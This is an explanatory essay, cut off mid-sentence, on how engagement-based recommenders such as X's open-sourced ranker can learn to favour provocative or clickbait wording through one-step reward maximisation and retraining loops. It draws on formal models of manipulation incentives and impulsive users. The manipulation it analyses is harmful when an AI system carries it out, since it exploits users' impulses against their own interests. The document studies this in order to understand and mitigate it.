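# How Recommenders Trained to Predict Clicks Can Learn One-Step Manipulation

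## How feeds are ranked by predicted clicks

A recommender system chooses and orders the items a user sees, such as posts in a social feed, videos on a home page or headlines in a news app. Many recommenders order items by how likely the user is to react to them. The operator picks one or more engagement metrics, which are measured reactions such as clicks, replies or seconds watched, and trains a model to predict them from past behaviour. A click predictor is a model that estimates the probability that a given user will click a given item.

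Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, call this engagement-based ranking. They write that in April 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok, according to reporting from December 2021, predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether the user would like it or comment on it. The method treats behaviour as a sign of what people want, a "revealed" preference, which can differ from their stated preference, what they say they want when asked. For example, a click on a headline is logged even if the person regrets it ten seconds later.

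Some researchers suspect that a model trained to predict clicks may learn that provocative wording gets more clicks. A feed sorted by those predictions will then show more provocative wording, even if nobody planned to influence anyone.

### From candidates to clicks

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network to open source parts of its recommender, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The company released the first version of its current code on January 20, 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026), and updated it in May. A much larger release followed in August (Hutchinson, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, 2026). Together, these releases make it possible to follow a single impression, meaning one showing of one item to one user.

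When someone opens X's For You feed, the system first gathers candidate posts. According to the code's documentation (X, 2026), some are recent posts by accounts the user follows, and others come from the rest of the platform. To find the others, one model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the system keeps the posts whose numbers best match the user's. It then drops duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

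A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, then takes in the user's history and the candidate posts and outputs a probability for each of several reactions. In May, X listed fifteen of these, including likes, replies, clicks, mutes, blocks and reports. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author went through the code with the help of AI, puts the number in the August code at about sixty, some of which are quantities such as expected seconds of viewing time. X writes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. So if angry posts get replies, the model can learn that from the record without an engineer having to write it down.

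The system then combines the predictions into one number:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

Each w is a weight that X sets. Most of the positive weights come from a Business Insider report, which Hutchinson (2026) relayed in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*. The figures for viewing time and user reports come from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*.

| Predicted reaction | Weight, August 2026 |
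|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Reply, quote or share by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Each second of viewing time | 0.004 |
| Report | −234 |

The weights apply to the chances that this particular user will like or report the post, not to counts of likes or reports. Some people misread them, dividing 234 by 0.5 and concluding that one report cancels 468 likes. The chance of a report is usually tiny, and the weights partly make up for how rare some reactions are.

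For example, using invented probabilities, a museum's photograph of a painting might have a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance that the user copies the link. Its score is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.12. A second post, which dares readers to disagree with it, has a 4% chance of a like, a 3% chance of a reply and the same 0.1% chance of a copied link. Its score is 0.02 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.19, so it ranks higher even though it is less than half as likely to be liked. An added 0.03% chance of a report would be enough to lower its score to that of the photograph.

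The system then lowers some scores. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. The system takes the 50 highest-scoring posts from the initial few thousand candidates, runs a last check for things like spam and violence, and shows 35.

Perhaps the user replies to the fourth post and ignores the rest. The platform stores what it showed, to whom, and what happened next. It later refits the predictor on these new records, which is called retraining. X gives no retraining schedule in its May documentation. The records include reactions only to items that an earlier version of the recommender showed. Chidambaram, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) call this selection bias in *Robust Post-Training for Generative Recommenders*. If the old model placed a post far down the feed, the new model has almost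 no reactions to that post to learn from.

Platforms also change their weights often, as Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* points out. When Twitter published its formula in 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*. Under the August 2026 weights, it counted as much as five. Mick, an X user who goes through each release with an AI model, concludes in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by December 2026 X had raised the weight on a like to 0.708 and moved "not interested" from −43.2 to −55.72. More changes may follow. In October, Elon Musk said that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

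### Supervised learning, reinforcement learning and the horizon

A click predictor comes from supervised learning, which means fitting a model to recorded pairs of inputs and outcomes so that it predicts the outcome. In a news feed, the input is a reader's history together with a headline. The outcome y is 1 if the reader clicked and 0 if not. Training adjusts the model so that its predicted probability p incurs a smaller penalty, usually this one:

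loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If the reader clicked, the penalty is about 0.1 if the model had predicted a 90% chance of a click and about 2.3 if it had predicted 10%. Over enough records, the average penalty is lowest when p matches the real click rate. The formula does not reward the model for causing clicks, so a headline that everyone ignores adds no more penalty than one that everyone opens, provided the model predicts both correctly.

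Reinforcement learning trains a system's choices by the reward they bring. A news feed of this kind would pick a headline, observe a reward such as a click, and shift towards the choices that had brought more. Often the aim is a total over many steps:

total = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H

The horizon, H, is the number of future steps whose outcomes count. A system with a horizon of one step is myopic. If a headline promises a scandal that the article doesn't contain, a myopic system counts the click but not the reader's irritation. With a horizon of a month of visits, the same headline may be a bad choice, because irritated readers come back less.

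The myopic case can be modeled as a contextual bandit, where the system makes each choice from the information it has at that moment and only the immediate reward counts. Sorting headlines by predicted click probability is one way to solve this problem, because if the predictions are accurate, the top headline has the highest expected immediate reward. A supervised model plus a sort is therefore a myopic decision-maker, even though its training involves no reinforcement learning.

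A recommender's training method and its time horizon are separate choices. A reinforcement learner can be set to maximize only immediate reward, and an operator can use supervised learning to predict a longer-term outcome, such as whether the reader returns next week.

### Training practice in 2025 and 2026

The core of X's published ranker is a transformer trained by supervised learning on sequences of past engagement. It outputs probabilities, which are combined into a score using fixed weights. The nearest thing to reinforcement learning that *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes is an optional bandit that shows users posts with few views to see whether they like them. X turns it off by default.

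The formula shows that a predicted reply counts for more than a predicted like, but it is harder to establish what the live model has learned about which posts draw replies. X released a trained model that outsiders can run, but it is a miniature with two transformer layers. Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist, argued in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the code is less transparent than one might assume, now that a transformer controls the selection.

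Generative recommenders, a newer family of systems, treat a user's history as a sequence and predict the next item, much as a language model predicts the next word. Chidambaram and colleagues name SASRec, HSTU and OneRec as examples. The basic training is still supervised, and researchers call it behaviour cloning because the model copies what users did. It copies accidental clicks and clicks on clickbait as faithfully as the choices people enjoyed. These models also learn about items purely from behaviour, with no information about what the items mean, so a recommender could promote clickbait because similar users had clicked on it, without processing the headline.

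After this imitation phase, the recommender can be trained further with reinforcement learning. One approach, borrowed from chatbots, is to train a reward model to estimate how much a user will value an item, then train the recommender to choose items with high estimates. When Chidambaram and colleagues tried this, their reward model did no better than a simple average for each item. The recommenders they optimised against it learned to choose items that the reward model overrated, and their performance on the real metrics collapsed.

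The team's preferred method returns to supervised learning. It weights each logged example by exp(r/λ), where r is the observed reward, such as a star rating, and λ controls how steeply the weight rises with the reward. An item rated 5 counts about 55 times as much as one rated 1 when λ = 1, and about 7 times as much when λ = 2. The method beat the alternatives on three public datasets and one proprietary one, but its proponents ran these tests themselves, and the results are weak evidence of what platforms run today.

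All of these methods are myopic, including the reinforcement learning. Chidambaram and colleagues model each recommendation as a contextual bandit because their objective is "to maximize immediate reward". If an operator used clicks as that reward, the same weighting would favour whatever people click, including clickbait.

There is less evidence about recommenders that optimize over longer horizons. Carroll, Chan and colleagues wrote in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) that many platforms, including YouTube and Meta, seemed to be considering reinforcement learning on long-term metrics, originally in part to reduce clickbait. They also noted that almost all popular platforms keep their recommenders proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily tell how far the change has gone.

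### The one-step hypothesis

Carroll and colleagues also thought it plausible that angry content and clickbait spread on social media partly because of "one-timestep manipulative incentives". In their usage, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward, or lowers its loss, during training. They suggested that the recommender learns features such as whether a post provokes anger or uses sensational language, and ranks posts with those features higher because they bring engagement.

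They cautioned that network effects and supply and demand probably explain at least part of the pattern, and that a system may fail to act on an incentive because it has too little data or capacity. In support of their claim, they pointed out that companies have had to push angry posts and clickbait down the ranking explicitly. X may now be doing something similar. On Mick's reading of the December code, X labels posts that press people to reply, share or click. It describes the label for replies as removing predicted replies from the ranking, though Mick could not confirm that the final switch was on. A company would have little reason to push such posts down if its ranker already left them at the bottom, but a ranker could lift them simply because many users want to read them.

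Carroll and colleagues took the spread of such posts, and the companies' efforts against it, as some support for the idea that recommenders can learn to manipulate, and that deployed ones may already have done so. A formal model or a simulation can show that a click predictor is able to learn such exploitation, but only measurements of live feeds can show that deployed recommenders have learned it. People also dispute whether to call the result manipulation, which Carroll and colleagues say depends on incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

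Here, one-step manipulation means raising the immediate reaction by exploiting a user's impulse or weakness with the item on the screen. A headline that withholds the one fact the reader wants may be an example. Multi-step manipulation means changing a user over several steps so that later reactions are easier to get. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that nudges someone into a long video series, which the person then keeps watching because of the hours already spent. Addiction is also multi-step, since no recommender can addict a user in a single step. A system that maximises r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H can gain from changing the user now if the change brings more reward later. A myopic system maximises only r₁, so it gains nothing from later rewards.

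People can select for long-term effects when they choose between myopic systems. Platforms run A/B tests, in which they show different groups of users different rankings and compare the results. This is an example of an outer loop, meaning any process that selects among trained models or settings by their measured results. Carroll and colleagues warn that retraining and tuning short-term predictors in this way might still create pressure towards long-term manipulative strategies. Suppose a team tests two click predictors for three months and keeps the one whose users spend more time in the app. Each predictor has a horizon of one step, but the team has selected on three months of behaviour, so it probably kept the more habit-forming predictor if the two differed in that way.

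## Why a click predictor can learn to favour provocative wording

A single click predictor can learn to favour provocative wording during ordinary training, much sooner than months-long A/B tests can select for habit-forming rankers.

### Click ranking as one-step reward maximisation

*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) models the choice of a story for Yahoo's front page as a contextual bandit. When a user arrives, the system sees features of the user and of each candidate article, and picks one article. It receives a payoff of 1 if the user clicks and 0 if not, and uses the result to improve later choices.

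For user x and article a, the expected payoff is:

E[r | x, a] = 1 × p(click | x, a) + 0 × p(no click | x, a) = p(click | x, a)

An article's expected payoff is therefore its click probability, so sorting by that probability solves the one-step problem. Bandit researchers call this the greedy policy, where a policy is any rule for choosing what to do in each situation. The predictions can be inaccurate as long as they put the articles in the right order. If the real click rates are 4% and 6% and the model predicts 8% and 12%, the feed still picks the article with the 6% rate.

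Reinforcement learners usually aim for a discounted total:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. At γ = 0, only the first reward, r₁, counts. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls a learner with this setting "completely myopic".

The match extends to the training data. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, estimates the value Q(x, a) of taking action a in situation x. It does so by fitting Q to this target:

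r + γ × (highest estimated Q in the next situation)

With γ = 0, the Q-learning target is r, which is 1 after a click and 0 otherwise. A click predictor trains on the same labels. Q-learning usually penalises squared error, whereas a click predictor uses a logarithmic penalty, but both penalties are lowest on average when the estimate equals the true click rate. Given the same ample data and flexible enough models, the two methods should rank the items the same way.

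The same reasoning applies to feeds that predict several reactions. If the reward is 5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, the expected reward is 5 × P(reply) + 0.5 × P(like), which has the form of X's ranking score. Accuracy matters more here, because a model that doubles every reply probability but leaves the like probabilities unchanged can change the order of posts.

Sorting by click probability is also the best one-step choice for a list of items, if the items don't affect each other's chances of being clicked. Suppose users look at the top slot 80% of the time and at a lower slot 20% of the time. If a headline that 4% of its viewers click sits above one that 6% click, the expected number of clicks is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.044. Swapping them raises it to 0.8 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.056.

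### How the preference gets into the model

A click predictor can learn which wording gets clicks by comparing rows in a log. Each row holds the user, the headline and whether the user clicked, usually within seconds of seeing it. The model never has to trace a click back to something the feed showed last week, so it hardly faces the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which earlier steps led to an outcome, such as which of sixty moves lost a chess game. That problem accounts for much of the difficulty of reinforcement learning. A contextual bandit has "only one timestep per episode", as *Edge-Compatible Reinforcement Learning for Recommendations* (2021) puts it, so there are no earlier steps that could share the credit.

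In a hypothetical example, a news app shows a plain headline and a provocative one 1,000 times each, to similar readers and in similar positions.

| | Plain | Provocative |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 40 | 60 |
| Share of clickers who are satisfied | 75% | 30% |
| Satisfied reads | 30 | 18 |
| Clicks that disappoint | 10 | 42 |

A click predictor learns to estimate 4% for the plain headline and 6% for the provocative one, so the feed shows the provocative one. Clicks rise from 40 to 60 per 1,000 impressions, while satisfied reads fall from 30 to 18. The log doesn't record whether readers were satisfied, so the model treats the 42 disappointed readers' clicks like any others. If the operator surveyed readers and trained the same model to predict satisfied clicks, it would estimate 3% for the plain headline and 1.8% for the provocative one, and the plain headline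 would rank first. The provocative headline would rank first only if more than half of the people who clicked it were satisfied.

A logistic regression adds up a weight for each feature and converts the total into a probability. In this example, one feature is 1 for provocative headlines and 0 for plain ones. After each impression of a provocative headline, training changes that feature's weight by an amount proportional to y − p, where y is 1 for a click and 0 for no click, and p is the predicted probability. If the model starts by predicting 4% for everything, each click raises the weight by 0.96 units and each non-click lowers it by 0.04. Over the 1,000 impressions, ignoring the small changes in p, 60 clicks raise it by 57.6 units and 940 non-clicks lower it by 37.6, for a net rise of 20. The weight stops rising on average at about 0.43, where the model predicts 6% for provocative headlines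 and 4% for plain ones.

None of this requires a theory of why people click. The arithmetic would be the same whether the feature stood for a useful summary or an insult. A neural network can learn much the same pattern without a hand-made feature.

A gap of 20 clicks between two headlines is only about two standard errors, which is fairly weak evidence on its own. But a model that recognises provocative wording can pool evidence across thousands of headlines. With 100,000 impressions of each kind and the same click rates, the gap would be about twenty standard errors. Large platforms can therefore detect much smaller differences than this one.

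### A gain that arrives tomorrow

Suppose the app can show either an ordinary video or a trailer for a series. Users click the ordinary video 6% of the time and the trailer 3% of the time. But seeing the trailer, even without clicking it, makes users more interested in the series, which raises their click rate the next day from 6% to 12%.

| Shown today | Expected clicks today | Expected clicks tomorrow | Total |
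|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary video | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Trailer | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The trailer gets more expected clicks over two days, but a one-step ranker never picks it because its first-day click rate is 3%, compared with 6% for the ordinary video. With a discount factor γ, the trailer is worth 0.03 + 0.12γ and the ordinary video 0.06 + 0.06γ, so the trailer is worth more only when γ is above 0.5.

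If the app had shown the trailer to some people anyway, their extra clicks the next day would be in the log. A model that takes the user's history as input might learn that people click more the day after they see the trailer. But it would use this to predict clicks on that later day. The trailer's own rows would still have a 3% click rate, so the trailer would still rank below the ordinary video.

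In a contextual bandit, as Murphy defines it, the system's choice doesn't affect which situation comes next. The trailer breaks that assumption, but the one-step ranker behaves as though it held. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it were absent. The trailer's delayed gain is hidden in this sense, although selection by an outer loop could reveal it.

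Krueger and colleagues also warn that hiding an incentive does not necessarily prevent the behaviour. A provocative headline might get a 6% click rate today and also leave readers more irritable, and so easier to provoke, tomorrow. A one-step ranker would show it for today's clicks and make readers more irritable as a side effect. Because it is trained only on immediate clicks, the ranker also has no incentive to promote a beginner's guide to astronomy that may get few clicks on the day but make a year of astronomy articles more enjoyable.

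### What the logs have to contain

A model can learn how provocative wording affects clicks only if the logs contain both provocative and plain headlines. Ideally the wording also varies within similar situations, such as two reports of the same football match shown to similar fans. Otherwise the model may be unable to separate the effect of the wording from that of the subject. A feed that carries posts by millions of people will probably have plenty of both kinds of variation.

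The model must also be able to represent the difference between provocative and plain wording. A model that takes the text of headlines as input can apply what it has learned to a new headline, whereas a model given only an identification number for each headline must learn about each one separately. Li and colleagues used features of articles and users so that evidence about one article could inform predictions about another. A model with a single weight for provocative wording adds the same amount to the score for every reader, while a more flexible model may learn that such wording works on a particular reader late at night and puts off someone else.

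Finally, the link between wording and clicks has to be causal, or close to it. Click logs contain many links that aren't. *Optimizing Ranking Systems Online as Bandits* (2021) uses a model in which a user clicks an item only if the user examines its position and finds the item attractive. *Optimizing Ranking Systems Online as Bandits* thus separates two causes that a raw click rate mixes together. Suppose, for example, that users examine the top slot 80% of the time and a lower slot 20% of the time, and that they find 10% of headlines attractive whatever the wording. An editor who likes provocative headlines has put most of them at the top:

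| Wording | Top slot | Lower slot | Clicks per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provocative | 750 shown, 60 clicks | 250 shown, 5 clicks | 65 |
| Plain | 250 shown, 20 clicks | 750 shown, 15 clicks | 35 |

Provocative headlines seem almost twice as likely to be clicked, although the wording makes no difference. Position is a confounder because it affects clicks and is correlated with wording. A model that takes position as an input can avoid the mistake, because provocative and other headlines have the same click rate within each slot, 8% at the top and 2% lower down.

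Subject matter can confound the comparison in the same way, because writers may save their most excitable wording for scandals that people would have clicked on anyway. In this case, though, the ranker can get more clicks even if the wording doesn't cause them. It chooses between finished items and can't rewrite them, so if excitable wording reliably marks a scandal, promoting items with that wording will bring in the scandal's clicks. For ranking, the link that matters is between showing the item and getting the click. But concluding that the system exploits wording, and not just interest in scandals, requires evidence about the wording itself. Experiments that give the same story different headlines can provide it.

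### Exploration

Even a well-specified model learns only from reactions to items the feed has shown. For this reason, *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (2010) describes choosing ads from a click log as "not a standard supervised learning problem". Fitting the predictor is ordinary supervised learning, but the policy that chooses which items to show determines which examples are collected.

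A greedy ranker can fail to learn that provocative wording works. Suppose the app tries its first provocative headline on 20 people. If each has a 6% chance of clicking, there is a 29% chance that nobody does. A ranker that uses the observed click rate as its estimate then puts the headline's rate at zero and goes back to plain headlines, which have had at least a few clicks. It collects no more data on the provocative headline, so the mistake can last indefinitely.

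Exploration means sometimes choosing an item that doesn't look best, in order to learn about it. In the simplest version, called ε-greedy, the system shows a random item with a small probability ε and the best-looking one the rest of the time. Li and colleagues' own algorithm, LinUCB, directs its exploration at items it knows little about. It scores each article like this:

score = predicted click rate + α × uncertainty

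The algorithm's click prediction comes from ridge regression, a standard supervised method, and a second term favours articles with little data behind them. If α, the weight on the second term, is zero, the algorithm is just a supervised click predictor followed by a sort. So the practical difference between a one-step bandit learner and a click ranker can be a single exploration term. On a Yahoo dataset of more than 33 million events, the algorithm got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored the features of users and articles.

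Some rankers can do without deliberate exploration. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) identifies when a purely greedy learner, which never explores deliberately, succeeds. Success means that, whatever data the learner started with, its regret (the reward lost by not always making the best choice) grows more slowly than the number of rounds. When rewards are a linear function of the features, the paper finds that the greedy learner succeeds if the situations it encounters are diverse enough, but may fail if they vary in only a few ways. If the learner can assume only that similar situations and actions have similar rewards, it fails in almost all cases.

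A large feed has some of this diversity by default. Different users have different candidate posts, so a post that ranks thirtieth for one person may rank second for another. Users also see many posts per visit, including some that the model rates poorly. It is hard to tell from outside whether this is enough for a given platform. Exploration is usually good engineering because it helps new writers and niche subjects find readers, but it also makes the ranker more likely to learn to favour any wording that gets people to click against their better judgement.

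A lack of exploration can also make a ranker overrate provocative wording. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies decision-makers who see outcomes only for the cases they accept. A bank, for instance, learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. The paper proves that retraining only on accepted cases can push a model as far from the right answer as its settings allow, even when its predictions don't affect anyone's behaviour.

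The proof uses a toy example that carries over to headlines. Suppose 90% of headlines are plain, 10% are provocative, and readers click every headline they see. The model has one adjustable number, which can't go below zero. Raising it increases the predicted click rate for provocative headlines and lowers it for plain ones. Training on all the headlines would set the number to zero, and the model would score both kinds alike. But suppose the first model scores provocative headlines slightly higher and the feed shows only those. The next model is then trained only on provocative headlines, all of which were clicked, so training raises the number to its maximum. That model gives plain headlines the lowest score it can, although readers would have clicked every one. Real click predictors are much less rigid than this, but their predictions for items the feed doesn't show are also guesses.

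### Retraining as policy improvement

The predictor's loss doesn't reward causing clicks, so the pressure towards more clicks has to come from the cycle of ranking and retraining. This cycle is a form of policy iteration, a reinforcement learning method in which a learner estimates how good each choice is and then switches to the choices that look best. Here, supervised learning produces the estimates, and sorting items by predicted clicks selects the ones that look best.

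Suppose the current feed shows item a to user x with probability π(a | x). Its expected clicks per visit are an average:

Σ π(a | x) × p(click | x, a)

The next feed shows only the item with the highest click probability, which is at least as high as any average of the candidates' click probabilities. So if the predictions are accurate, each retraining does not lower expected clicks, given the same users and candidates.

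In the headline example, a feed that starts by showing the two headlines equally often gets 50 clicks and 24 satisfied reads per 1,000 impressions. After one retraining, it shows only the provocative headline and gets 60 clicks and 18 satisfied reads. It would stop there if the candidates and their click rates never changed, but new headlines keep arriving. Suppose 8% of people click on a new, even more lurid headline, and only 15% of those who click are satisfied. Once the model has learned this, from exploration or from similar headlines, the feed gets 80 clicks and 12 satisfied reads. Clicks rise and satisfied reads fall at every stage, even though no model plans more than one step ahead.

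Repeating the loop doesn't lengthen the horizon either. The trailer ranks below the ordinary video in every round, because each refit uses the same measure, immediate clicks.

So far the click rates have stayed fixed while the feed learned about them. In practice, a prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the example of a platform that predicts watch time and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently, which in turn affects how long people watch them. In the simplest version of the model, with a squared-error loss, each retraining gives:

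new prediction = s + β × old prediction

Here s, which Hardt calls the stable signal, is the part of the watch time that doesn't depend on the model, and β is the strength of the feedback. Suppose s is 10 seconds and β is 0.5. Starting from a prediction of zero, successive retrainings give 10, 15 and 17.5 seconds, and the predictions approach 20. Starting from 100 seconds, they give 60, 40 and 30, and again approach 20. In general, the predictions settle at s / (1 − β) if β is between 0 and 1. If β is larger, they grow without limit, but Hardt shows that a large enough penalty on big predictions makes them settle.

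A video that got an undeserved early boost loses it over time, and if β is the same for all videos, they end up in the order of their stable signals. Hardt suggests that the stable signal might be something like the video's quality, but the mathematics doesn't require that. If a provocative title holds people for an extra four seconds in every round, those four seconds are part of the stable signal, and retraining will preserve them.

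The ranking can also be wrong when β differs between videos, a case that Hardt's formulas cover. A video with s = 10 and β = 0.5 settles at 20 seconds, while one with s = 8 and β = 0.7 settles at about 26.7 and ranks higher despite its weaker signal. If prominence boosts provocative videos more than others, perhaps because people want to see what everyone is arguing about, retraining would add to their advantage.

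Hardt's model assumes that every item stays in the data, although some may become very rare. Valdrighi and colleagues' example shows what can happen when items can drop out. Exploration therefore affects both what the first model learns and whether later models can correct it.

Retraining may also change who is in the data. Krueger and colleagues describe a media outlet whose inflammatory content attracts people with extreme views and drives away moderates. This can look like an improvement in the recommender's performance, since the remaining users click more. A one-step ranker has no incentive either to cause or to prevent this change in its audience. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study a related problem, in which an app learns from its existing users to draw conclusions about all potential users. They find that, in the worst case, the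 existing users fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite. They also find a trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it. A provocative feed could thus appear more and more accurate for the people who stay, while the app's data become less and less informative about the people it has put off.

### Cats, dogs and newsfeeds

In a thought experiment that AI safety researchers have debated online, a company promises to show people only unbiased news. Readers label stories as biased or unbiased, and the company trains a system to get as many "unbiased" labels as possible. The system might learn to show one blatantly biased story because it makes the twenty stories around it look fair.

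One commenter was surprised by the more general claim that training a system on tasks involving people gives it an incentive to manipulate them. They pointed out that a neural network trained to tell cats from dogs doesn't manipulate anyone into agreeing with its labels, and asked why a network trained on articles labelled "biased" and "unbiased" would be different. Another commenter replied that supervised learning would probably fail at the task, since bias is a much more complicated concept than a cat, and that the manipulation would come from reinforcement learning. The first commenter then asked why reinforcement learning would do well at a task that supervised learning couldn't do.

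The first commenter has a point that the reply doesn't really answer. Whether a model manipulates readers depends on where the label comes from and what happens to the model's output, while how hard the concept is to learn makes little difference. A model that learned to predict readers' labels perfectly, and did nothing else, would not manipulate anyone.

In the cat-and-dog case, each photograph's label is fixed before the model runs, so the model can improve only by becoming more accurate. In a newsfeed, the label is a person's reaction to an item that the system selected. If the system had picked another headline, that person would have had a different reaction, or none. The system can therefore get more clicks by choosing items that provoke them, and its predictor learns to recognise the features that do so.

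One-step manipulation requires both that the model's training labels are human reactions and that its predictions determine what people see. A researcher could train a click predictor on old logs, find that it gives provocative headlines high scores, and publish the result without influencing any readers. The labels would be human reactions, but the model wouldn't select what anyone saw. An app could use a network that tells cats from dogs to show people only cats. That network would select what people saw, but a photograph's appeal to viewers' impulses wouldn't affect whether it was labelled "cat". If the app instead trained the network to predict which photographs people tap, and showed those, the network would be a click ranker and might learn to favour kittens that appear to be in danger.

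Carroll and colleagues argue that identifying a system's incentives requires looking at the whole training setup, including the data, and not just the training objective. They draw on a formal test under which a system has an incentive to control something if it can affect its own reward through it. In a feed optimised for clicks, the path to reward runs from the choice of headline, through the reader's curiosity or anger, to the click. A model that fits a fixed set of old records has no such path, because its outputs can't change those records. The path appears when the operator uses the model's predictions to choose what people see.

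Krueger and colleagues make a similar distinction within supervised learning. An incentive to shift the data can be present only if the model's outputs influence later data. One-step exploitation does not require this incentive. In the headline example, readers' click rates stay at 4% and 6% throughout. The system has only learned which headline they respond to more and shown it to them, without changing them or making them more predictable.

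The objection holds for the particular trick in the thought experiment. Readers label the blatantly biased story "biased", so a supervised model that scores each story separately would give it a low score, and the feed would leave it out. The biased story makes readers more likely to label the other twenty stories "unbiased", but a model that scores one story at a time can't credit it for that. The result could change if the model scored whole pages. The page with the biased story would get twenty "unbiased" labels out of twenty-one, while a page without it might get only fifteen. If the logs contained enough pages of both kinds, a supervised model could learn the difference, and a one-step ranker would choose the page with the biased story.

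## Models of users and publishers when clicks and value differ

The headline example assumed that most people who clicked the provocative headline were disappointed. Several formal models offer possible explanations for why people keep clicking on things they regret. Some also cover publishers, who can change what they write to suit the feed.

### An impulsive and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest finishes the bowl without really meaning to, and a kind host takes this as a sign of enjoyment and refills it. The platform in the paper's model likewise wants users to be happy but sees only what they do, so it can harm them without being greedy.

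Each user has two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to the current item. System 2 thinks ahead and decides whether to visit the platform at all. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the user's real ones. Three numbers describe the content:

- v, its value, is how much system 2 gets from an average item while it is still interested.
- q, its span, is the probability after each item that system 2 still wants more.
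- p, its moreishness, is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, which then moves on to the next item whatever system 2 wants.

A fourth number, W, is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time an item takes.

A visit has two phases. In the first, system 2 is interested, and gains v − W per item for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. In the second, system 2 has had enough, but the user stays until an item fails to appeal to system 1. That takes p/(1 − p) more items on average, each of which costs the user W. Adding the phases gives:

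utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Moreishness lengthens the session and lowers the utility. If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away and both are zero. For example, with v = 3, q = 0.8 and W = 1:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

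Sessions are longest, at 15 items, when p = 10/11, where the utility is exactly zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the content that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit. If the content is any more moreish, the user quits "cold turkey".

The platform can't infer any of this from session lengths alone. Sessions of ten items might come from content with q = 0.9 and p = 0, which gives the user a utility of 20, or from content with q = 0.8 and p = 0.83, which gives a utility of about 5.

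Moreish content can be good for users, since people sometimes enjoy the things that grab them. Suppose each item's value rises with its moreishness, so that v = 3 + p. Utility then rises from 10 to a peak of about 11.5 at p = 0.55, where sessions last about six items. As p increases further, sessions keep getting longer, reaching nearly 20 items at p = 0.94, by which point utility has fallen to zero.

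Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement and utility can peak at different content only if the most engaging content is more moreish than the highest-utility content, or has a longer span and a lower value per item. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done, which involves no impulse. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement gives users close to the best utility available.

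The model describes session length, but much the same should apply to a one-step ranker. While system 2 is interested, the user continues to the next item with probability q + (1 − q)p. With q = 0.8, raising p from 0 to 0.5 raises that probability from 80% to 90%. A model trained to predict whether people continue would therefore favour moreish items. It might do more harm than a system that maximised engagement with full knowledge of users, because that system would stop just short of driving them away. A log of impressions doesn't record users' decisions to stay away.

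The model doesn't cover addiction, because it assumes that items don't change the user. It also assumes that system 2's preferences determine what is good for the user, which someone who thinks an evening of silly videos is worth having for its own sake might not accept. But the model suggests a practical check, which is to survey people after their sessions. As sessions get longer, satisfaction eventually falls if moreishness exceeds span and eventually rises if span exceeds moreishness.

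### How far ahead a user must plan

Users might be able to fix the problem themselves by ignoring what they don't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out when this is worth the effort. In its version of the two-system model, system 2 decides whether to engage with an item and system 1 decides for how long.

One of Shirali's examples is a person who opens a music app at work to listen to calm music, but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The singer's songs keep the person listening longer, which benefits the app. The person can teach the app to play calm music by refusing those songs. But the person also enjoys them, so refusing them means giving up some enjoyment now for a better playlist later.

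In the hard case, so many other users like the tempting item that the algorithm shows it by default. Refusing it is then worthwhile only if:

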